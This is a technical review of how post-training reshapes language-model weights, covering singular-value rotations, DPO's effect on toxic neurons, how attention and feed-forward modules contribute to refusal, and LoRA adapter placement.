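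The clear exception is attention's output matrix, whose singular values grew by 36% to 41% in all four reasoning models. This growth makes attention's additions to the residual stream larger relative to those of the feed-forward layers. He and Cao suggest that this encourages longer reasoning. But all four models come from DeepSeek, so the growth could also come from that company's training recipe.

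### Directions that turn together

He and Cao's second finding is that input and output directions turn almost identically. They compared each tuned matrix with its base version by calculating

$$Q_U = U_{\text{base}}^\top U_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad Q_V = V_{\text{base}}^\top V_{\text{tuned}},$$

and found that $Q_U$ and $Q_V$ were nearly equal. They describe post-training as one scaling factor $\alpha$ and one shared rotation $Q$:

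$$W_{\text{tuned}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}Q)(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})(V_{\text{base}}Q)^\top.$$

Both patterns appeared in attention and feed-forward matrices. They also appeared in three models trained with reinforcement learning and in instruct models from the Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which Wu and colleagues had analysed. The output embeddings followed the shared rotation less closely, which is another reason to suspect that they influenced the word lists.

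He and Cao call these patterns a fundamental law of post-training, but the shared rotation may just be what small updates do. Let $P_{ij} = u_i^\top \Delta W v_j$ be the part of an update that connects input direction $j$ to output direction $i$. For small turns, the average turn between directions $i$ and $j$, and the difference between the turns on the output and input sides, are

$$\text{average} \approx \frac{P_{ij}+P_{ji}}{2(\sigma_j-\sigma_i)}, \qquad \text{difference} \approx \frac{P_{ij}-P_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}.$$

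When two singular values are close, the first denominator is tiny and the second is not, so the left and right singular vectors turn by large and nearly equal angles, as in the example with 22.6° and 22.4°. Even a random update would have this effect. He and Cao compared against a base model pretrained on different data, whose weights differed far more. A random update of the same size as the tuning update would be a better control.

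### Swapping singular values and directions

He and Cao also tested whether the tuned singular values matter. They kept a tuned model's directions but replaced its singular values with the base model's, multiplied by one rounded factor for each type of matrix. For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the swap raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 85.1% to 85.6%, and lowered it on the harder MATH-500 from 65.5% to 61.7%. With singular values from the differently pretrained model, it scored zero on every test.

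After the swap, the reasoning version's score on GSM8K rose from 62.9% to 69.5%. Its average answer also shrank from 540 tokens to 427. The tests cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so this version may have scored higher partly because it finished more often.

To test the directions, He and Cao restored the base model's directions on one side of each attention matrix and kept the tuned directions on the other. The models then produced nonsense and scored zero. The researchers conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what post-training teaches.

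That conclusion goes too far, because the mixed matrix can be much further from both models than they are from each other. In the example with nearly equal singular values, combining the tuned output directions with the base input directions gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.94&-0.38\\0.38&0.92\end{pmatrix}.$$

The base and tuned matrices differ by 0.01 in one entry, while this matrix differs from both by about 0.4 in two entries. The failure shows that input and output directions have to match, but it doesn't show that the rotation contains what the model learned.

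The researchers then rotated the reset side by the rotation they had measured on the other side, separately for attention and feed-forward modules. If both sides had rotated identically, this would recover the tuned model exactly. The table gives GSM8K scores for the instruct models. The first number in each pair is for restoring the input side, and the second is for restoring the output side.

| Base model | Tuned model | Attention restored | Feed-forward restored |
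|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.1 | 84.5, 84.0 | 61.5, 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.8 | 95.2, 94.3 | 86.1, 94.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 30.2, 31.2 | 24.1, 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.2 | 94.1, 93.9 | 93.6, 94.9 |

The shared rotation describes attention layers better than feed-forward layers. Restoring the input side of the feed-forward matrices lowered the smallest model's score by 24 points and made the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B stop working altogether. The feed-forward test changes several times as many weights as the attention test, so more error can build up, and these results may have little to do with what feed-forward layers do.

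### How far the directions turn

To avoid the problem of neighbouring directions mixing, researchers can compare whole groups of directions. Zhu and colleagues, in *The Path Not Taken*, took the top $k$ output directions before and after training and calculated the principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two groups:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\!\left(U_{\text{base},k}^\top U_{\text{tuned},k}\right).$$

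Here $\sigma_i(\cdot)$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. If directions only mix within the group, all the angles are zero. They found that supervised tuning rotated the top directions much more than reinforcement learning did. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports angles of more than 10° after supervised tuning and less than 0.5° after reinforcement learning in one representative layer.

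*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), however, examined query, key and value matrices and found nearly the same rotation angles for both methods, from 25–30° for the leading directions to almost 90° for the last ones. The singular values hardly changed. These are all attention matrices, so substantial rotation is not limited to feed-forward layers.

*ISO* (2026) matches directions of the same rank in both attention and feed-forward layers. Under reinforcement learning, the average angles between matched directions were small in both kinds of layer. After supervised tuning, many matched directions were nearly perpendicular, and matching by rank then becomes much less informative, according to the paper.

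Large rotations of the leading directions also don't seem necessary for learning a new task. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalised changes to how each matrix connects its top 768 input and output directions. The researchers trained three instruct models on maths with and without the penalty, and the penalty reduced rotation in most layers. The table shows average scores on six maths tests and on six tests of other abilities.

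| Model | Tests | Before training | Ordinary tuning | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| | Other | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| | Other | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| | Other | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty didn't reduce the maths scores, and the Qwen models lost less of their other abilities with it. Some of the rotation in ordinary tuning therefore appears to be a slightly harmful side effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning works by rotating the main directions of stored knowledge towards the user's task, although the experiment used only maths data and applied the penalty to all seven types of matrix.

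### Which part of the update matters

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, split the update itself into three parts, using the base matrix's directions as coordinates. With $P = U_{\text{base}}^\top \Delta W V_{\text{base}}$, the parts are:

- **Reshaping**, the diagonal of $P$, which changes how strongly the matrix stretches an existing direction.
- **Rotation**, the rest of $P$, which connects existing input directions to different output directions.
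- **Routing**, the part of $\Delta W$ that the base matrix's directions can't express.

They added parts of the update to the base weights and tested the resulting models on five maths benchmarks. Twenty-five training steps, from 11 series of models, had raised the average score by at least one point. In 24 of them, the model without the reshaping part of the update scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained model.

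The exception was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, which lost 20.3 points. Without reshaping, it often failed to reach an answer, and the word "Wait" appeared 172 times per answer instead of 46. He and Cao found enlarged output matrices in this model, among others, so scaling seems to matter there.

In most of the other cases, reshaping held about 1% of the update energy or less, and removing a random part of the same size also had little effect. The results are therefore better evidence that the other two parts are sufficient than that reshaping is unimportant. Qi and colleagues also use "rotation" more broadly than in everyday speech, to include any change in how existing directions connect, even one that alters the singular values.

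Qi and colleagues pooled all seven types of matrix and left the comparison of attention with feed-forward modules to future work. That comparison will have to account for the shapes of the matrices. A square matrix has no routing part, because its directions already span every possible input and output. In a matrix with a short side $m$ and a long side $n$, an update spread evenly at random would have a fraction $1 - m/n$ of its energy in routing. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share is zero for the query and output matrices, 75% for the key and value matrices, and 71% for all three feed-forward matrices. Across whole modules, the share is about 15% for attention and 71% for feed-forward, so even random changes would make routing look like a special property of feed-forward layers.

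## What preference and safety tuning change: toxicity and refusal

Statistics over whole weight matrices reveal little about any particular behaviour. For toxicity and refusal, researchers have traced in more detail how tuning changes the words a model writes. In both cases, feed-forward modules produce most of the measured difference, but it is less clear that changes in their own weights cause it.

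### The DPO objective

Preference tuning starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model. RLHF trains a model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this problem:

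$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO assumes that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Substituting the reward gives a loss that needs no reward model:

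$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The margin is the quantity in the large brackets. It is zero at the start of training because the two models are identical. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers are 20 tokens long. If training multiplies the probability of every preferred token by 1.65 and divides that of every rejected token by 1.65, the margin reaches 2 and the scaling factor falls to 0.12. A larger $\beta$ makes the factor shrink sooner, so the model stays closer to the reference.

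This pull acts on the probabilities of answers and affects the weights only indirectly. It can still keep weight changes small, because training starts at the reference weights and a modest change in probabilities rarely requires a large change in weights. But it is probably not the main reason the changes are small. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a KL penalty had limited impact on how many weights changed. ORPO and SimPO, two preference methods without a KL penalty, left 76.9% and 86.5% of weights unchanged in the models they examined, compared with 81.4% for DPO on Tulu 3's 8B model. Low learning rates and short training runs also limit how much the weights can change.

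### The 2024 account: toxic neurons that no longer activate

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. GPT-2 medium is a small, older model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer.

They first trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the residual stream, was right 94% of the time. They then searched for neurons whose value vectors (the vectors that neurons write to the stream) point in nearly the same direction. The closest matches promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer's stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

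For DPO, the researchers built 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each with one toxic and one nontoxic continuation. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Yet every set of weights they compared, in both attention and feed-forward modules, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic value vectors remained almost unchanged.

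After tuning, the toxic neurons activated less. A neuron activates when the residual stream matches its key, and the keys hadn't changed, so the stream must have moved. Lee and colleagues call this movement an offset, and it carries the stream out of the regions where toxic neurons activate.

They traced the offset to many small changes in the value vectors of earlier feed-forward layers. Most of these vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector shifts by −0.5 along some direction, the neuron's output shifts by +0.05 along it. The comparison covered only feed-forward vectors, so it doesn't show how much attention contributed to the offset.

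A small intervention on the tuned model restored its original level of toxicity, which confirms that DPO had not removed its capacity for toxic output. The conference version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* extends the study to Llama-2-7B.

### Small shifts across all neurons

*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an early test of whether DPO works by deactivating toxic neurons, attributed only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to the neurons that were deactivated. If DPO worked mainly this way, deactivating those neurons directly should have about the same effect.

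Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the test on four models. In each, they picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe. They then ran the base model with these neurons' activations set to their average values after DPO. This method, called activation patching, shows how much of the effect passes through the chosen neurons. The last two columns give the reduction in toxicity as a share of DPO's own reduction.

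| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-lowering neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The 2024 account fits best in GPT-2, the model it was based on, but explains only a quarter of the effect there. It explains almost none of the effect in Llama and Gemma.

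To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction changed. If $w$ is the probe, scaled to length one, neuron $i$ lowers toxicity by

$$\Delta_i = \left(a_i\, d_i - a_i'\, d_i'\right)\cdot w,$$

where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are its activation and value vector before DPO, and $a_i'$ and $d_i'$ are the same quantities afterwards. The value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, so most of the difference comes from the activations. These shifted by an average of 0.66% in Llama and 16.71% in Mistral, with the other two models in between. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it.

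An invented example shows how such a near-even split can matter. Suppose a model has 50 toxic neurons and 100,000 ordinary ones. DPO lowers each toxic neuron's contribution by 0.01. It changes each ordinary neuron's contribution by only 0.001, with 53% moving away from toxicity and 47% towards it.

| Neurons | Calculation | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 50 × 0.01 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary, moving away | 53,000 × 0.001 | −53 |
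| Ordinary, moving towards | 47,000 × 0.001 | +47 |
| **Total** | | **−6.5** |

The toxic neurons moved ten times as far as the others but account for only 8% of the total change. The 53–47 split is also far from chance. If each ordinary neuron had moved in a random direction, their combined change would typically have been about $\sqrt{100{,}000}\times 0.001 \approx 0.3$ instead of 6.

In this example, patching only the neurons that moved away from toxicity would produce eight times the effect of DPO. The actual results, in the last column of the results table, range from 85% to 121% of DPO's effect, so a model's toxicity does not simply follow the sum of its neurons' contributions.

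Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. Neurons that point towards toxicity helped by activating less (or more negatively), and neurons that point away from it helped by activating more. In Llama, each group has about a quarter of the helpful neurons. Any neuron that lowers toxicity must fall into one of these groups, so the existence of the groups is not a finding about DPO. Patching the helpful neurons lowers toxicity, while patching all the others raises it above the base model's level. This is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the probe measures something real.

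A second experiment supports the idea that tiny shifts are enough. The researchers left the weights unchanged and shifted the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction lowered toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but made the quality of the text somewhat worse.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also describes DPO's effect as diffuse, with small changes across many tokens and layers. The paper's own method instead mainly changed the deeper layers' representations of the toxic tokens.

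A single probe may oversimplify toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three toxic directions in GPT-2 instead, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. They patched only feed-forward neurons, so their patching doesn't show whether attention or feed-forward weights caused the shifts in activation.

### Transfer across languages

Training in one language can reduce toxicity in others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to several multilingual models using only Lee and colleagues' English pairs. They sampled 25 continuations for each toxic prompt in 17 languages. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. They trained the larger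 models through small adapters, which probably explains part of the weaker effect.

Li and colleagues found that the toxic neurons in mGPT are multilingual. They took the 100 value vectors closest to an English toxicity probe and kept the 36 whose neurons were active on English toxic prompts. Some of these vectors promote words with related meanings in several languages at once. The same neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and their activations fell in all 17 languages after English-only training.

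Manually lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is compatible with the finding that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because Li and colleagues chose how far to lower the activations, while Yang and colleagues used the values that DPO had produced. A few neurons can be enough to control a behaviour even if training mostly changed it in another way.

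Toxicity fell least in languages that mGPT represents least like English. Across languages, the reduction in toxicity correlated with how often the model's internal representation of a sentence could be used to identify its English translation ($r = 0.73$). Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and mGPT was also pretrained on less text in those languages.

The result may not extend to other kinds of safety training. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages.

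### Measuring recognition and refusal separately

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm and then begin its answer with words such as "I can't". In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately for each module. They compared 18 pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 27 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

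For recognition, they trained a linear probe on the vector $u$ that one module adds to the residual stream:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w\cdot u + b).$$

Each probe outputs an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher value than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

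For refusal, they converted the residual stream $h$ into a score $z_t(h)$ for each token $t$, as if the model had to answer at that point. With a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens, the refusal evidence is

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_t(h)} - \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_t(h)}.$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of refusal tokens to that of compliance tokens. If refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.2 and compliance tokens 0.1, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

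A module's refusal writing score is the change in this evidence when the module adds its update:

$$\mathrm{RWS} = \mathrm{RES}(h + u) - \mathrm{RES}(h).$$

Finally, Weng and colleagues subtracted each module's average score on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, so a module that promotes refusal equally for every prompt scores zero. Summing these differences over all layers gives the net writing of a model's attention modules, $S^A$, and of its feed-forward modules, $S^M$.

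These two totals have a useful property. Each module's score starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. In a tuned model, every prompt also ends with the same template token, so harmful and harmless prompts start with the same evidence. It follows that

$$S^A + S^M = \text{final evidence on harmful prompts} - \text{final evidence on harmless prompts}.$$

In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, attention contributes −0.05 and feed-forward 12.32, for a total of 12.27. This total means that the odds of a refusal token are, on average, about 200,000 times higher for a harmful prompt. The split between the modules is more informative than the total, which will be large in any model that has learned to refuse.

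### Results across 18 pairs

Attention updates had a higher average AUC than feed-forward updates in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. Adding an early attention update also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, whereas adding a feed-forward update made almost no difference. Feed-forward updates contain information about harm, but it may largely repeat what is already in the stream.

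Post-training did not systematically raise the AUC of either module, so base models already recognise harmful requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) supports this with a different method. In OLMo-3, moral content was easy to read from the model's activations throughout pretraining, but the direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones had only a weak counterpart in the base model (cosine similarity 0.155).

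Refusal writing changed much more. Net writing by feed-forward modules rose in all 18 pairs, and net writing by attention rose in 12. In every tuned model, feed-forward modules wrote more than attention did. The table gives three other summary measures.

| Measure | Module | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative writing as a ratio of positive | Feed-forward | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| | Attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
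| Positive writing on refusal words, relative to control words | Feed-forward | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| | Attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive writing in the last quarter of layers | Feed-forward | 23.01% | 63.86% |

Before tuning, some feed-forward layers promoted refusal on harmful prompts while others suppressed it almost as strongly. Tuning removed much of this opposition. The control words, drawn from 16 matched vocabularies, show that the modules did not simply start writing more strongly in every direction. The last row shows that the writing moved towards the end of the network, since an even spread would put about 25% of it in the last quarter.

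The results could depend on which words count as a refusal, so the researchers repeated part of the analysis with four word lists on three models. Feed-forward writing was higher in the tuned model than in the base model in all 12 cases, and higher than attention writing in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with one of the longer lists, where attention writing was 7.73 and feed-forward writing was 7.16.

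When six of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, probes could detect harm during the reasoning, but the feed-forward layers wrote only a weak refusal signal. That signal rose sharply just before the first word of the visible answer, to a median of 16.76. The same rise occurred with reasoning switched off, so it seems tied to the start of an answer rather than to the reasoning.

Recognition and writing scores also help distinguish kinds of error. Harmless requests that models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than harmless requests they answered, and usually stronger refusal writing. Some harmful requests that got past a model's safeguards still had fairly high recognition scores but weak refusal writing. Weng and colleagues used the scores to decide when to add a reminder about safety or helpfulness to a prompt. Averaged over three types of error, the error rate was 30.3%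 with both scores, 35.0% with writing alone and 38.1% with recognition alone, so each score contains information that the other lacks.

### The same input for both models

In their main comparison, Weng and colleagues gave tuned models their chat template and measured them just before the answer, but they measured base models at the last token of the plain prompt. Part of the difference could therefore come from the format.

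As a control, they gave both models in six pairs the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured them at the final colon.

| Model | Net feed-forward writing, base | Tuned | Share in last quarter, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
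| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Net writing rose in all six pairs, although only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. The shift towards late layers mostly disappeared, and the share in the last quarter of layers rose in just two pairs. The jump from 23% to 64% in the main results therefore seems to depend heavily on the chat format.

The control covers only feed-forward writing, so it can't show whether the difference between feed-forward (18 of 18 pairs) and attention (12 of 18) would hold with matched inputs.

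### Restoring downstream outputs

Weng and colleagues also tested whether attention's effect on refusal passes through later feed-forward modules. The experiment used tuned models and pairs of matching harmful and harmless prompts:

1. Run the model on the harmless prompt and record its refusal evidence.
2. Run it again, but replace the attention updates in some middle layers with those from the harmful prompt. The evidence for refusal usually rises.
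3. Repeat step 2, but reset the feed-forward updates in some later layers to their values from step 1.
4. Calculate how much of the rise has disappeared.

The share removed is $B/T$, where $T$ is the rise in step 2 and $B$ is the part of that rise that disappears in step 3. For comparison, the researchers reset the attention updates in the same later layers instead. The results below come from 50 prompt pairs that were not used to choose the layers, and they also include the reverse exchange.

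| Model | Feed-forward reset | Attention reset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative value means the reset made the effect larger. Later feed-forward modules clearly carry more of the effect than later attention modules, especially in Qwen and Gemma.

The change also appeared in complete answers. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts when unmodified, 58 with the attention updates exchanged, and 16 after the feed-forward reset. But with reasoning on, exchanging the attention updates hardly changed how often it refused.

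The choice of layers mattered less than one might expect. In a related test on the same three models, resetting the selected feed-forward layers removed 64% to 87% of the effect, and resetting randomly chosen later ones removed 30% to 84%. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting even the selected layers removed only 11% to 19%. Attention therefore seems to influence refusal through many feed-forward layers in some models, while in others this route accounts for little of the effect.

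### Module outputs and module weights

All of these refusal measurements concern what modules write, which depends on their inputs as well as their weights. Let $F$ be a feed-forward module in the base model and $F'$ the same module after tuning, with inputs $x$ and $x'$. The change in its output has two parts:

$$F'(x') - F(x) = \left[F'(x) - F(x)\right] + \left[F'(x') - F'(x)\right].$$

A module's output can change because its own weights changed or because its input did. As in the earlier "Answer in French" example, tuning could change only an attention head and still make a later feed-forward module write more.

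The matched-input control doesn't rule this out, because it gives both models the same text but their residual streams still differ after the first tuned layer. The steady AUC of attention updates doesn't rule it out either. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so it would stay the same if tuning made attention's harm signal four times stronger.

The refusal writing score also favours modules near the output. It counts only changes that already affect refusal words, while an early attention head may write a signal that becomes a refusal only after a later feed-forward module processes it. The restoration experiment suggests that this often happens, but it compares two prompts in one tuned model rather than a tuned model with its base. To separate the two parts of the change, researchers would have to run the base model's feed-forward weights on the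 tuned model's inputs.

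## Training only attention or only feed-forward weights

To test whether training one kind of module is enough, researchers freeze the other kind and see how well the model learns. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show this. In the best-known experiment, training only the feed-forward weights worked as well as training both, and training only the attention weights worked less well. This may be because feed-forward modules hold most of a model's weights.

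### Matching the number of trainable weights

If attention-only training matches full training on a task, changes to attention are sufficient for that task. If it does worse, the task may require changes to feed-forward weights, or the attention-only run may have had too few trainable weights or an unsuitable learning rate. Success with one module doesn't mean that training only the other would fail. In the "Answer in French" example, training either the attention head or the neuron could make the model answer in French.

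The number of trainable weights is the main confound. Llama-3.1-8B has 1.3 billion attention weights and 5.6 billion feed-forward weights, so simply freezing one module or the other gives a very unequal comparison. With LoRA, researchers can even out the numbers by choosing a different rank $r$ for each module. The rank is the shared inner width of the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a weight matrix with input width $d_{\text{in}}$ and output width $d_{\text{out}}$, the number of trainable weights is

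$$N = r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}).$$

In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of rank adds the following numbers of trainable weights:

| Matrix | Input width + output width |
|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 |
| Key | 5,120 |
| Value | 5,120 |
| Output | 8,192 |
| **Attention, total** | **26,624** |
| Gate, up and down | 18,432 each |
| **Feed-forward, total** | **55,296** |

At the same rank, feed-forward adapters have about twice as many trainable weights as attention adapters. Halving their rank nearly equalises the two. Over the model's 32 layers,

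$$\text{attention: } 32 \times 256 \times 26{,}624 \approx 218 \text{ million}, \qquad \text{feed-forward: } 32 \times 128 \times 55{,}296 \approx 226 \text{ million}.$$

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares these two configurations but lists them at 0.25 and 0.24 billion weights. An extra adapter on the matrix that scores the vocabulary would explain the difference. That matrix is 4,096 by 128,256, so its adapter would add 34 million weights at rank 256 and 17 million at rank 128. With this addition, the formula reproduces all four parameter counts in the article.

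Even when both conditions train the same number of weights, the feed-forward adapters modify a much larger part of the model than the attention adapters do.

### From attention-only to all layers

When Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, they adapted only attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. But in *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) describe conflicting advice about where to place adapters. A 2022 study found that adapters in feed-forward modules sometimes worked better. Hu and colleagues later wrote that the best placement depends on the model and the task, but still suggested starting with attention.

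Hayou and colleagues propose choosing the matrices separately for each task. Their method scores each type of matrix by how much more strongly it responds to the task's inputs than to random vectors of the same size. It then adds adapters to the types with the lowest scores, which are the least adapted to the task so far.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, two earlier studies also favoured feed-forward modules. In the 2023 paper on QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, adapting both modules worked best, followed by feed-forward only and then attention only. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024 and often cited as Biderman et al.) found that attention adapters gave no further benefit once the feed-forward modules had them.

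That study mainly compared LoRA with full training. On programming and maths, LoRA at the usual low ranks did substantially worse than full training but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Full training produced updates with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow.

Common advice now is to put adapters on all linear layers, as the guide *LoRA Without Regret* recommends. The guide shows how to reproduce the Thinking Machines Lab results with Hugging Face's TRL library. But its reproduction compares LoRA with full training, so it doesn't independently confirm the lab's result about which modules to adapt.

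In a small test, *Method comparison* from PEFT, another Hugging Face library, matched rank-10 adapters on the feed-forward matrices with rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices. The feed-forward version scored higher than the attention version, which reached 48.2%. Adapting everything isn't always necessary. In *Auto-Features* (2026), leaving adapters off the linear-attention projections of a hybrid model, while keeping them on the feed-forward modules of every layer, made no measurable difference.

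### The Thinking Machines Lab experiments

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two supervised datasets, Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. It measured success by the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the example answers. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for every condition and kept the best, which makes the comparison fairer because the best rate can differ a lot between configurations. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training.

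The comparison of modules used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts: each layer has many feed-forward modules, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. The researchers gave every expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight.

In both models, attention-only training did clearly worse than feed-forward-only training. In Llama, this held even when the attention adapters had rank 256 and the feed-forward adapters had rank 128. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The same pattern appeared on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 and in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems.

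Training only attention was less effective on MATH, and a lack of storage space can't easily explain why. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning provides about one bit of information per answer, because the model learns only whether the answer was right. With 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, that is about 320,000 bits. By the formula above, even rank-1 adapters on attention alone have about 852,000 trainable weights, which is enough room for that information.

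The supervised results need more careful interpretation because loss is averaged over all the tokens in the example answers, so it reflects facts, formatting and tone as well as whether the model follows the instruction. Feed-forward training could reduce the loss mostly by improving predictions that have little to do with following instructions. The MATH result is closer to a test of behaviour because its reward depends on correct answers.

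The experiments also don't show that attention keeps working as it did before, because feed-forward training changes the input to every later attention head.

These results do weigh against Wu and colleagues' suggestion to train attention first when using LoRA.

### The gradient-kernel explanation

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation based on how learning one token affects the prediction of another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to all the trainable weights. The empirical neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two such gradients:

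$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j.$$

A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ that makes token $j$ more likely changes the log-probability of token $i$ by about $\eta K(i,j)$, where $K$ is the kernel. A large positive $K(i,j)$ means that training on one token also makes the other more likely. Two training methods with similar kernels should learn in similar ways, at least while the weights stay close to their starting values.

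A dot product is a sum over weights, so the kernel splits into two parts:

$$K = K_{\text{attention}} + K_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

If every weight contributed equally, the attention weights in a Llama-3.1-8B layer would supply 19% of the kernel and the feed-forward weights 81%. Training only the feed-forward weights would then be close to training the whole model, but training only attention would not. According to the article, Malladi and colleagues showed that LoRA applied to all layers has approximately the same kernel as full training.

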